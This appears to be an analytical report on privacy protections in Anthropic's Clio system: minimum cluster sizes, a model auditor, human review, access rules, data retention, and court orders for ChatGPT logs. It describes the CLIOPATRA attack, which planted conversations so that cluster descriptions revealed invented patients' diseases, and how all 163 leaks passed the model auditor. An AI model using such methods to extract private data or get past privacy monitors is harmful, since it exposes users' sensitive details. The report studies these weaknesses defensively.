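| Published clusters containing planted strings | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters whose summary leaked a string | 50 | 0 |
| Planted strings in published clusters | 1,835 | 1,699 |
| Planted strings leaked | 51 | 0 |

The defended version published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and stripped the summaries of email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and strings resembling the planted ones. Mehta concludes that simple safeguards can eliminate the measured leakage.

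Redaction probably accounts for most of this reduction. Mehta did not test redaction and the minimum separately, but the counts allow a rough estimate of their effects. Without defences, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked them into their summaries. All 32 clusters that met the minimum contained planted strings, so if the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of them would have leaked without redaction. The minimum alone would then have cut the number of leaking clusters from 50 to 30 at best. It would have done so by reducing the number of clusters published, and those that remained would have leaked about as often as before.

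The planted strings were easy to catch because the redaction patterns were written to match the kinds of string that Mehta had planted. Redaction would miss a person described in ordinary words, and so would the test, which counts only exact copies. The summaries also came from software that quotes users directly, not from a language model. Such software is almost bound to leak, whereas Clio's models paraphrase, so the rate of 50 in 52 is weak evidence about Clio. The minimum of 25 also applied to conversations, not users.

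### Rare behaviour disappears

In Mehta's experiment, the minimum removed 41% of the clusters, and so hid a large share of the separate topics. Those clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings and, since the strings were scattered at random, probably about 7% of the conversations.

The main drawback of a minimum is that it can hide rare behaviours, including those that people concerned about safety would most like to see. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, like those in the outside teams' 2026 studies, a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would appear five times on average. With a minimum of 15 conversations, its chance of being shown as a separate cluster is about one in 4,400. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the same behaviour would occur 200 times daily.

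Rare behaviour can also disappear before anyone applies a minimum group size. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so five requests for help with forging prescriptions may end up among hundreds of ordinary questions about pharmacies. The cluster's description will probably cover only the ordinary questions. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

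Anthropic's 2026 guidance to researchers explains that the company merges some clusters that are too small instead of discarding them, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. Merging keeps the conversations in the totals but can mislead readers. If Clio merged 12 conversations about forged prescriptions with 10 about careers in pharmacy, a reader might conclude that 22 people had a general interest in pharmacies.

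The minimum also hides more about small groups than large ones. A language used in one conversation in a thousand would account for about 250 conversations in a sample of 250,000. If those conversations covered just 20 topics, each topic would have an average of 12.5, so almost nothing about how the language's speakers use the assistant would pass a minimum of 15, while English speakers' use would appear in detail. Safety runs avoid this problem because they have no minimum, but outside researchers see only the results of research runs.

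### Should the minimums be higher?

Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after an outside audit in 2026. A higher minimum extends protection to larger firms and villages, and makes it harder for one person to fill a cluster using extra accounts. It also leaves more people in each group when someone combines several facets. Mehta recommends at least 25 conversations, and more for subjects such as mental health and legal advice. But the experiment tested only 25, and Mehta leaves a comparison with 10, 50 and 100 for later work, so the results don't show which minimum is best.

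Cluster size does less to keep personal details out of a description, though each person is still safer in a larger cluster. The model that describes a cluster reads at most 50 of its summaries, so in a cluster of m conversations, where m is at least 50, the chance that it reads any particular summary is 50/m. That is 5% in a cluster of 1,000. In a cluster of 25, the model reads every summary.

The chance that the model reads somebody's identifying details does not fall in the same way. About 1.5% of Clio's summaries still contained such details in the 2024 test. If they were spread evenly, the chance that a random 50 would include at least one is

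1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

Keeping those details out of the description depends on the instructions to the model and the checks that follow, whatever the minimum group size. This is as true for a cluster of 60 conversations as for one of 60,000.

The usual objection to higher minimums is that they lose detail. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a minimum of 15 hides most behaviour rarer than about one in 17,000, while a minimum of 100 hides most behaviour rarer than one in 2,500. A company can make up for this by analysing more conversations. At the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues used, a run on 2.5 million conversations would cost about $1,200. A minimum of 100 would then hide most behaviour rarer than one in 25,000, which is less than a minimum of 15 hides in the smaller sample.

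That makes a strong case for higher minimums in studies of ordinary use. Reading more conversations can help groups reach those minimums, but it also raises the chance that any particular user is in the sample, which weakens the protection that sampling gives. And if only 40 people in the world do something, no sample will contain 100 of them.

### Harm to a whole community

Published results can hurt people without identifying anyone, by revealing something sensitive about a whole community. Tamkin and colleagues call this a violation of group privacy and list it among Clio's remaining risks. They compared languages and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for elderly people, which is harmless. If the same method had shown that speakers of a minority language asked unusually often about forged residence permits, the police or employers might treat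 all of its speakers with suspicion, including those who had never used Claude.

A minimum group size does not protect a community from a harmful finding about it. A finding about 50,000 people is more convincing than one about 50, so it can do more damage. Removing people's names does not help either, because the harm comes from naming the community. A company could withhold the breakdown by language or country, but then nobody could use the data to learn whether an assistant serves some communities worse than others.

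Anthropic's 2026 threat model leaves most of this outside its definition of a privacy harm. The definition covers groups so narrow that membership exposes individuals, and the threat model says that wider concerns "should be addressed in study design and approval". It argues that the purpose of the research is to find patterns in large groups, and that blurring them would ruin the data. This is true, but protecting a community then depends on reviewers foreseeing how others might use a result before they know what the result is. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's own legal and privacy teams reviewed the studies' design.

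Mehta raises a related harm that can occur even if nobody misuses the findings. People who hear that a company publishes summaries of sensitive conversations may stop asking for help with subjects such as domestic violence, immigration or, in hostile countries, their sexuality. Being told that every cluster has at least 25 conversations may not reassure them much, especially if a published cluster describes exactly what they were about to ask.

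## Checking summaries before people see them

A cluster that meets the aggregation threshold can still have a description that identifies someone. In research runs, Clio therefore uses a model auditor to read the finished text and remove clusters that reveal too much. In 2026, Anthropic added human review for results it shares with outside researchers.

### How the auditor scores a cluster

The auditor reads a cluster's name and two-sentence description and rates from 1 to 5 how well they protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues published its prompt, which defines each score, gives 12 worked examples and requires a written justification before the score. The examples below come partly from the prompt and partly from the paper's account of the scale.

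| Score | What the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a handful of people | Avery Billet has launched a cheese line called "Dairy Devils" |
| 2 | A particular company, school or community | A job application to a local seafood restaurant in Polke, Maine |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An email inviting the user's family to Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
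| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for the difference between lists and sets in Python |

Clusters that score 3 or more stay, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

The auditor judges only whether the text helps identify somebody. In the prompt, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in it indicates who the user is. A conversation about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris also scores 5, because the names of famous politicians reveal nothing about the person asking. A program that blanked out every name could not distinguish names that reveal who the user is from names that don't, which is a good reason to use a model here.

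Every example in the prompt that scores 1 or 2 contains the name of a person, programme, shop or town. None shows an unnamed person who could be identified from their age, job and illness together. The definition of score 1 covers any information that could identify an individual, so the auditor can reject such a description, but the examples steer it towards looking for names.

The auditor also has no access to the conversations or their individual summaries. If a description mentions a dentist with lupus, the auditor cannot determine whether this applies to the whole cluster or to one person in it.

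### What 98% accuracy means

Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, 607 safe and 630 unsafe. The safe examples were real clusters from a Clio run. To make the unsafe ones, models and human annotators added fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, to safe clusters. The auditor scored 98% of the examples on the correct side of the cutoff between 2 and 3.

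This is good evidence that the auditor notices a private detail that someone has added to clean text. It is probably much weaker evidence about leaks that arise in other ways. For example, several ordinary facts may identify a person only in combination, a model may mistake an unusual surname for a mineral, or a description may repeat a phrase from a document that the user's colleagues would recognise. The safe half of the test is also weak, because if the curators overlooked a subtle leak in one of the real clusters, the test counted the auditor as correct for passing it.

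An accuracy of 98% leaves about 25 errors, and the paper does not divide them into missed leaks and false alarms. The auditor could have missed anywhere from none of the unsafe examples, if every error was a false alarm, to 4% of them, if every error was a missed leak.

The test set was about half unsafe, whereas unsafe clusters should be rare in practice, and this changes what the auditor's errors do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a run produces 10,000 clusters, that 1% of them are unsafe, and that the auditor errs 2% of the time on safe and unsafe clusters alike. It would then remove 98 of the 100 unsafe clusters and pass 2. It would also remove 198 of the 9,900 safe ones:

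100 × 0.02 = 2 unsafe clusters passed

9,900 × 0.02 = 198 safe clusters lost

Two thirds of the 296 clusters the auditor removed would have been harmless. The removals greatly improve privacy, cutting the share of unsafe clusters from one in 100 to about one in 4,850. Researchers lose 2% of their results, though probably not a random 2%, since false alarms are more likely for clusters about particular places and organisations. Staff could recover the harmless clusters by reading everything the auditor rejected, but they would then also read the 98 it was right to hide.

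The illustration assumes that real leaks look like the ones in the test. If the auditor missed half of the leaks that actually occur, 50 unsafe clusters would pass instead of 2, and we couldn't tell this from its test score.

The error rate also affects how to read the earlier result for instructed extraction, in which the same auditor counted about 1.5% of conversation summaries as private. An auditor that wrongly flagged 2% of safe texts would produce a similar figure even if none of the summaries were private. The true figure could equally be higher if the auditor missed subtler leaks. Anthropic had also validated the auditor on cluster descriptions, not on single conversations or their summaries.

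### Finding no unsafe clusters

In the same 2024 test, Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor score the cluster descriptions. Nearly all received a 5 and the rest a 4. The researchers wrote that the remaining private information had fallen to "undetectable levels".

How much this proves depends on the number of clusters, which the paper does not give. The test covered 5,000 conversations, and the paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, the test would have had only 50 clusters. Even if 3% of all Clio's clusters were unsafe, a random sample of 50 would contain no unsafe ones about a fifth of the time.

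Statisticians usually ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean result became a one-in-twenty surprise. For 50 clusters, that is the value at which

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

A clean result from 50 clusters is therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, or nearly 60 unsafe clusters in a run that produces 1,000. If the test covered 25,000 conversations, the figure in another table in the paper, there would have been about 250 clusters and the upper limit would fall to 1.2%. Unsafe clusters at that rate could still be detected in a run with thousands of clusters.

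The measurement is also circular. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cluster descriptions and, under a different prompt, audited them. Anthropic used that same auditor to measure how well the whole system protected privacy. If the model fails to recognise a detail as identifying, that detail could get past both steps and also be missed in the measurement.

Related models tend to judge privacy alike. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 13 models and 677 people rate how private 250 texts were, including blog posts, emails and medical questions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two Claude models in the study scored 0.86 with each other, while pairs of people averaged 0.54. The models may agree because both are right, so this does not prove that they make the same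 mistakes. But if a second model nearly always agrees with the first, its opinion adds little.

Anthropic could have reduced this problem by having people score a sample of the final descriptions. Its staff checked by hand whether the names of 183 clusters were accurate, but the privacy figures come only from the auditor.

### The auditor's failure on 163 clusters

*CLIOPATRA* tested the auditor on descriptions known to leak. The researchers planted conversations in their own copy of Clio to make it reveal the diseases of invented patients, and in 163 clusters they could read the right disease from the description. They ran the system with four families of models and audited each description twice, once with a model from the family that wrote it and once with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

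Neither auditor gave any of the 163 descriptions a score of 1 or 2, so Clio would have shown them all. Of these descriptions, 57.7% received a 5, the score for text that identifies nobody. By the calculation used above, an auditor that flags none of 163 leaks probably catches fewer than 2% of leaks of that kind. The auditor in Anthropic's test, however, caught nearly all of the inserted names and addresses.

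The researchers had not tried to disguise these leaks, and the descriptions openly included details such as the patient's age, gender or symptoms. In its justifications, the auditor wrote that the text contained no explicit identifiers such as names or locations, that age and gender are common demographic information, and that the symptoms and conditions were generic. Each of these observations is reasonable, but the auditor made the mistake of assessing the details separately when together they made the patient recognisable.

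The scale probably caused this result, because every auditor in the test worked from it and its examples all depend on names. A blind spot shared within one family of models does not explain it, because models from other companies had written 137 of the 163 descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed those too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also much newer than the model Anthropic used in 2024.

The wording of a scale can greatly change the outcome. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that models tended to rate texts as more private than people did, the opposite of what happened in *CLIOPATRA*. But their scale covered sensitive content as well as identifying details, while under Clio's prompt even explicit content can count as privacy-preserving.

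*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models detect revealing combinations, suggests that a better auditor is possible. In one example, a traveller asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and meals with the grams of carbohydrate listed. Each request reveals little alone, but together they suggest diabetes. The benchmark has 5,000 synthetic messages containing groups of two to four such clues. Existing privacy tools did poorly on it, and models small enough to run on a user's own machine missed most of the groups altogether. Large commercial models did far better. But after training on examples from the benchmark, a small model with 4 billion parameters beat the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol.

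The detectors in *QuasiLeak-Bench* receive a profile of the sender and a list of the facts to hide, while Clio's auditor has no information about the people behind a cluster, which makes its task harder in that respect. The small model was also tested on new messages made by the same process as its training examples, so it might do less well on real text. Still, the result is good evidence that automatic checks can detect combinations.

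### Recognisable to whom?

The auditor's scores can be defended. If the world has 50 million men aged 47 and one in 2,000 of them has had lung cancer, 25,000 men fit that description, which is comfortably a pass on Clio's scale.

The man's colleagues might still recognise him, as Priya's might recognise her. Anthropic's scale and *CLIOPATRA* differ mainly on whether a summary has to keep colleagues, as well as strangers, from identifying a person.

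Anthropic's 2026 threat model borrows its adversary from British data protection guidance, which describes a "motivated intruder", a competent person who uses any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic lets this intruder use social media, public records, news archives and the most capable AI models, but only to find what any member of the public could reasonably obtain. That excludes a diagnosis that a friend mentioned over dinner. The attacker in *CLIOPATRA*, by contrast, may have learned about the target from a friend.

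A limit of this kind is needed in practice because almost any detail is recognisable to somebody, even if only to the user. A system that had to protect against readers with unlimited knowledge could hardly publish anything.

However, strangers seldom care who has lung cancer, and the people with the strongest reasons to look are often acquaintances, such as a former partner, an employer or a relative in a custody dispute.

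Recognition does harm when the acquaintance also learns something new, such as which disease a man has when they already knew his age and symptoms. Under Anthropic's threat model, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person is a privacy harm, even if the data never state it directly. Its example is working out that a particular person has a serious medical condition. The threat model also includes a criterion from draft European guidelines that released data should contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, and data can breach either standard without including a name.

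The standard Anthropic set itself in 2026 is stricter than the scale its auditor used in 2024. The threat model describes the current prompts as "substantially the same" as the published ones, which suggests that the scale is still less strict than the standard.

No scale will match everyone's idea of privacy. Agreement among all 677 participants in the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues was only 0.39. One of the texts they rated came from a woman who felt that her obsessive-compulsive disorder had made her a burden on her husband. She named nobody, and strangers would not know who she was, but her husband would probably recognise her within a sentence or two. People can reasonably disagree about whether that text is private.

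A narrower rule would avoid some of this dispute. A cluster description is supposed to be about a group, and a real group of 50 people almost never shares an exact age. An auditor could reject any description with details that seem to fit one person, such as "a 47-year-old man", without estimating how many such men there are. The rule would have caught the most obvious of the 163 leaks, but not a carefully disguised one.

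### Staff who read every cluster

For the 2026 studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic used the auditor and also had staff read every cluster before sending the results to the outside teams. The staff looked for threats to privacy and safety, and for clusters that seemed misleading. They redacted or removed the following shares of the open-ended clusters, which a model had named and described in its own words.

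| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The main reason was safety. Some clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules. The company passed most of these on because it thinks the public should know about misuse, but it held back those that explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards rather than what they were trying to do. In each case, Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

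*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford team's paper (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes the removals differently. It says that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for not complying with its usage policies. A reader might conclude that the Stanford data contain no misuse, but Anthropic says it left most of the misuse in. Anthropic's account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and comes from the people who did the editing.

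Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its appendix mentions a cluster that staff removed to protect a user's privacy. This could mean the earlier layers left nothing private to find, or that the reviewers could not recognise what was left. The percentages are the same in either case. Anthropic could find out which is true by planting unsafe descriptions among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers caught, much as it tested the auditor.

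Reading every cluster description is practical at this scale. At half a minute each, one person could read the 891 clusters the Stanford team received in about seven and a half hours. The 10,000 clusters in the earlier illustration would take more than two working weeks. Staying attentive is harder than finding the time. If the auditor had already removed all but two of the unsafe clusters, the reader would go through thousands of harmless descriptions for each unsafe one.

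### What a reader can notice without the conversations

A reviewer who sees only names and descriptions can spot a stray surname, a company's name or an oddly exact age. People also know things that the auditor's instructions leave out. For example, someone who grew up in a small town may know that it has only one vet.

Reviewers can also notice when a whole set of clusters looks wrong. In the Oxford study, Anthropic's staff removed every answer to one of the researchers' questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had led Claude to produce misleading descriptions. The percentages above exclude this question. Staff could not confirm their suspicion without the conversations. Shao and colleagues accept a similar limit, as they could not examine what happened in individual conversations.

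Other faults can't be seen in the text, because a fluent description of the wrong thing reads just like an accurate one. A reviewer who reads that users "sought advice on leaving a religious community" can't know whether this describes 300 people in many countries or mainly one congregation. Reviewers also can't easily tell when a phrase comes from someone's document. After staff had reviewed the 2026 clusters, outside privacy testers linked one of them to a popular open-source project through wording peculiar to that software. This exposed no user, and Anthropic did not count it as a violation, but a reviewer who had never used the software would have had no reason to question the phrase.

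Human reviewers also tend to miss the kinds of leaks that the auditor misses. *QuasiLeak-Bench* reports that people rarely spotted revealing combinations of details unaided, and that when they had a detector to help them, its abilities limited theirs. A company that showed its staff only the clusters an auditor had flagged would therefore gain little protection against leaks the auditor misses. Anthropic's reviewers avoided this problem by reading every cluster, but they still had to notice the combinations themselves.

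Software could give reviewers some of the missing information without anyone opening a conversation, by reporting how many of a cluster's summaries support each detail in its description. If 49 summaries mentioned a cough and only one mentioned lung cancer, a reviewer would see that the description had included one person's diagnosis.

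## Rules on who may see conversations and summaries

Instructions, minimum group sizes and auditors change what a text reveals, while access control only limits who may read it. Suppose a summary describes a 47-year-old dentist in Whitby with lupus, and only six reviewers can open it. At most six people will learn about the dentist's illness from that summary, but the restriction doesn't make her any harder for them to recognise.

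Well-anonymised text is still fairly safe if it leaks, whereas text protected only by access control then has no protection. However, access control does not require a model to recognise which details are identifying, so it protects a revealing combination of ordinary facts as well as it protects a name.

### Levels of access in Clio

Clio processes raw conversations in a restricted computing environment, and only clusters leave it. According to Tamkin and colleagues, only a small number of authorised staff can enter that environment and open individual records. Clio's "traces" feature shows example conversations from a cluster. Anyone using Clio on public or synthetic data can turn on traces, but for real users' data Anthropic restricts the feature to employees with an authorised business need, such as enforcing its usage rules.

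Anthropic tells users that its employees have no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research. That describes the analysts' ordinary work, but for the 2024 paper, reviewers read 200 real conversations to check the summaries Claude had written. Anthropic's safety software had flagged half of these conversations, and the other half were selected at random from consumer accounts. The reviewers did not see the conversations' metadata. Nobody would know whether to trust Clio without checks like this, but they mean that people sometimes read the conversations of users who are under no suspicion.

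### What safety runs leave out

Access control matters most in safety runs, because Anthropic switches off other layers for them.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation threshold | Yes | No |
| Model auditor | Yes | No |
| Staff can trace results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Business traffic | Left out of the 2024 results and the 2026 pilot | Partly included |
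| Customers with zero-retention agreements | Left out | Left out |

Tamkin and colleagues mention dropping only the threshold and the auditor, so the instructions to omit identifying details presumably still apply. Those instructions add little protection here, because someone who can look up the account behind a summary doesn't need a name in the summary to identify the user.

Anthropic has good reason to drop these layers, because an investigation has to identify particular accounts. A minimum group size would hide a lone offender, and an auditor would delete descriptions that named a victim or a targeted company, which investigators need to know. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated staff read some of its conversations, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone. This protects people whom Clio has grouped with offenders by mistake, although staff may have to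 read their conversations to discover the mistake.

One objection to this arrangement is that the same pipeline serves two purposes with very different levels of protection. Anthropic's published privacy measurements describe the version with every layer on. Users cannot tell which kind of run has included their conversations, and the same conversation could be in both. The threat model Anthropic published in 2026 also excludes the company's internal use of Clio, so the outside audit based on it did not cover safety runs.

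When Anthropic finds rule-breaking in a research run, it routinely passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. That team could then start a safety run on the same subject and trace the results to accounts. A conversation sampled for research could therefore help start an investigation of the person who wrote it.

Anthropic could fairly answer that the Safeguards team receives only aggregated data, and that the team could have started a safety run on that subject anyway. Building two separate systems would not help much, because users are protected by limits on who may see the results, not by which software produced them. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot judge how strict those limits are. Tamkin and colleagues write of a "small number" of authorised staff without giving a figure, which could mean 20 people or 200. Anthropic could publish that number, and how many conversations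 its safety runs cover, without helping anyone evade the runs.

### Equal limits for summaries and conversations

Anthropic applies a stricter rule to hierarchical summarisation, its method for studying one account closely. Sumers and colleagues say that every summary has the same access controls as the original text, and that only the Safeguards team uses the method. Applying the same controls to summaries may seem excessive, since a summary contains much less than its source.

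A summary can be more sensitive than the text it came from. If a user has 200 interactions of 10,000 tokens each, they total about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Few people would read that much, so the length gives the user some privacy, which a one-page summary removes.

A summary can also connect details that were far apart in the original. A user might ask about hospital parking in March, sick pay in April and where to buy a wig in June. A model that summarised all three might write that the user is probably having chemotherapy, though the user never told the assistant that.

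Such inferences can also be wrong. The summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe include an analysis of possible harms and a rating of their severity. If a model misread a chemistry teacher's orders for school supplies as an attempt to make explosives, the summary would contain an accusation that appears nowhere in the conversations. The Safeguards team can check the accusation because the model cites the interactions behind its conclusions, but someone who saw only a leaked summary could not.

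The rule is a minor restriction for Anthropic, since the people who read these summaries are already allowed to read the conversations. It would defeat the purpose of a research run, whose results are meant for people who are not allowed to read the conversations. To be safe for that wider audience, the results need minimum group sizes and an auditor.

### The terms of the 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that extended access to outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote its own questions, but Anthropic ran them on its own servers and shared only the resulting clusters and counts.

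Each run covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude's consumer app, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For METR's study, Anthropic used only conversations from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

Before running the questions on Claude users' data, Anthropic ran them on WildChat, the public collection of chats, so that the teams could see what kind of output to expect and revise their questions. Its legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions. Anthropic also treats the WildChat run as a defence against a malicious researcher, because staff would see what a suspicious question produced. This defence is limited, because a question designed to expose a particular firm or congregation would look harmless on WildChat if nobody there had mentioned it. Staff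 would then have to notice the problem in the question's wording, or later when they read the clusters.

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say over the findings, and the teams could publish results inconvenient for the company. They had about 60 days to analyse the data and share a first draft. Anthropic then asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its method.

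These terms gave the researchers considerable freedom, but Anthropic kept control of the data. Its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, made the final decision on what to share. Anthropic could also use its right to review accuracy to resist an unwelcome result, because people can disagree about whether a description is accurate. Nothing it has published suggests that it did. The company also chose groups that it already knew and trusted. That was sensible for a first attempt, but the pilot therefore provides little evidence of how the terms would work with a hostile or careless team.

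Anthropic has since published the exact outputs the teams received, so anyone can check the researchers' conclusions against the same data. Because access control no longer protects those outputs, any privacy the users still have depends on what the descriptions leave out. In a safety run, by contrast, privacy depends almost entirely on who has access.

### Insiders, new purposes and break-ins

Access rules reduce the number of people who could misuse private information, but an authorised reviewer might still look up a former partner or sell what they read. Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read the conversations with its most capable models that it has to keep. Approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled route, for example after automated systems have flagged something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

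Requiring a flag before access is probably more valuable than logging access, because it stops reviewers from browsing freely. Logging helps to deter abuse and to investigate it afterwards, but only if someone checks whether each access had a good reason. It also can't undo the loss of privacy once a reviewer has read something.

The company that writes the rules can also change them. Data collected for one purpose may later look useful for another, and each new use may seem reasonable on its own. In 2025, Anthropic added breakdowns by country and US state, after earlier listing their absence as a protection against misuse. This is a mild case, because the results were still aggregated. But once a company has the conversations and a tool for searching them by meaning, it could ask far more intrusive questions with little extra engineering. Privacy and civil liberties experts whom Anthropic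 consulted in 2024 raised the possibility that governments would want access too.

Intruders often get around access rules by posing as someone with permission. Anthropic reports that attackers misusing its models have stolen business customers' credentials, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring for unusual behaviour. An attacker with a reviewer's password would similarly look like the reviewer. Anthropic's 2026 threat model does not cover the security of its infrastructure, so the audit of its published clusters provides no evidence about break-ins.

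Companies can limit the damage from all of these failures by keeping less data, because nobody can steal or misuse a conversation that the company has already deleted.

### How long companies keep conversations

Anthropic's consumer users can delete a chat, and the company then removes it from storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. For business customers who use the API, the interface through which their own software calls the model, there is a fixed limit on how long Anthropic keeps data, and some can arrange for it to keep nothing. The table is based on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and a developer page from OpenAI that covers only its API.

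| API data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse |
| Content flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if needed to prevent harm |
| Safety scores for flagged content | Up to 7 years | No separate period given |
| Under a zero-retention agreement | Not kept, with exceptions | Not kept, with exceptions |

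Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged consumer chats, two years for the conversation and seven for its safety score, so the score can outlast the conversation by five years. If a classifier wrongly flagged a novelist's crime scene, the score could remain after Anthropic had deleted the text that showed the mistake. Keeping only the score exposes less of what the user wrote but makes such mistakes harder to correct.

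Zero retention is the strongest protection in the table, since a company cannot summarise, leak or hand over text that it no longer has. It also prevents the company from comparing requests over time to find misuse, which is why Anthropic has limited it for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all inputs to and outputs from these models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November. Eligible customers can still use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic describes this as temporary and may withdraw it.

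OpenAI still offers zero retention to approved customers, but reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. It would then keep the content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. To investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse so that staff can check them.

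In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. The difference has since narrowed, because Anthropic announced a system in September that resembles OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. In both, business customers can store the monitored data on infrastructure they control, while automated software looks for misuse across requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, whereas Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer's own staff and doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to review them.

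This keeps conversations away from the AI company's employees, but the reviewer may now be the user's colleague, who could recognise them from details that would mean nothing to a stranger. Many large firms already monitor their employees' work, so the extra exposure may be small there. Leaving reviews to the customer also works badly if the customer is the offender, particularly in a small firm where the same person might send the requests and receive the alerts. OpenAI can at least act on the category and severity without reading the content.

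### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

All these retention policies have an exception for legal requirements. A copyright case against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and other news organisations shows how much that exception can cover. The plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

In *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, the magistrate judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to preserve and separate all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, until further notice from the court. This applied even if users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws might have required it, so users could not count on the company's normal deletion policy. In January, Wang had refused a request to preserve everything and had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the logs of people who wanted them deleted.

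The parties then disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. In May 2025, the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion. They later sought 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million, which they selected using metadata that OpenAI gave them. The sample was random and ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample, which excluded API customers and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations.

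OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The news organisations had themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and hand over only the matches. It argued that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and that none of these users were parties to the case.

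Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Wang refused in December to reconsider. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations unrelated to the articles could still matter because they might support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, and he found no rule requiring the court to choose the least intrusive method.

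The judges relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the material. Like Clio's designers, they combined several imperfect protections. The protective order is a form of access control, but the court sets its terms, and OpenAI's opponents are among those allowed to see the material.

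Sampling protects individual conversations better than it protects people who have many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 20 billion eligible conversations and the news organisations picked 20 million of them at random. Each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. For somebody with 500 conversations, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

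Removing names from whole conversations also leaves many personal details in place. If Priya's request were in the sample, software might delete her name and phone number but leave her age, job and illness. The lawyers would probably have no interest in identifying her, and the protective order should discourage them from trying, so the risk to her is much lower than if OpenAI had published the conversation. National Law Review makes a similar point for companies, that de-identification reduces the risk without removing it and that access terms can matter just as much.

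Anthropic faced a similar demand in a case brought by the music publisher Concord, and in May 2025 a California court ordered it to produce a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI argued that this was a poor precedent because Anthropic had volunteered the sample, so the court had not needed to weigh users' privacy.

A company that kept only summaries would have less to hand over, but a court could demand the summaries if they were relevant. Clusters from a research run would reveal little about any one person. Summaries from safety work would reveal much more, because staff can trace them to accounts and a model may have described the user's behaviour in them as suspicious.

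In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. If they do not overlap with the earlier 20 million, OpenAI must produce 108 million logs in total, more than five times the number that the judges had counted as a safeguard two months earlier.

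## Summaries that help reviewers find misuse

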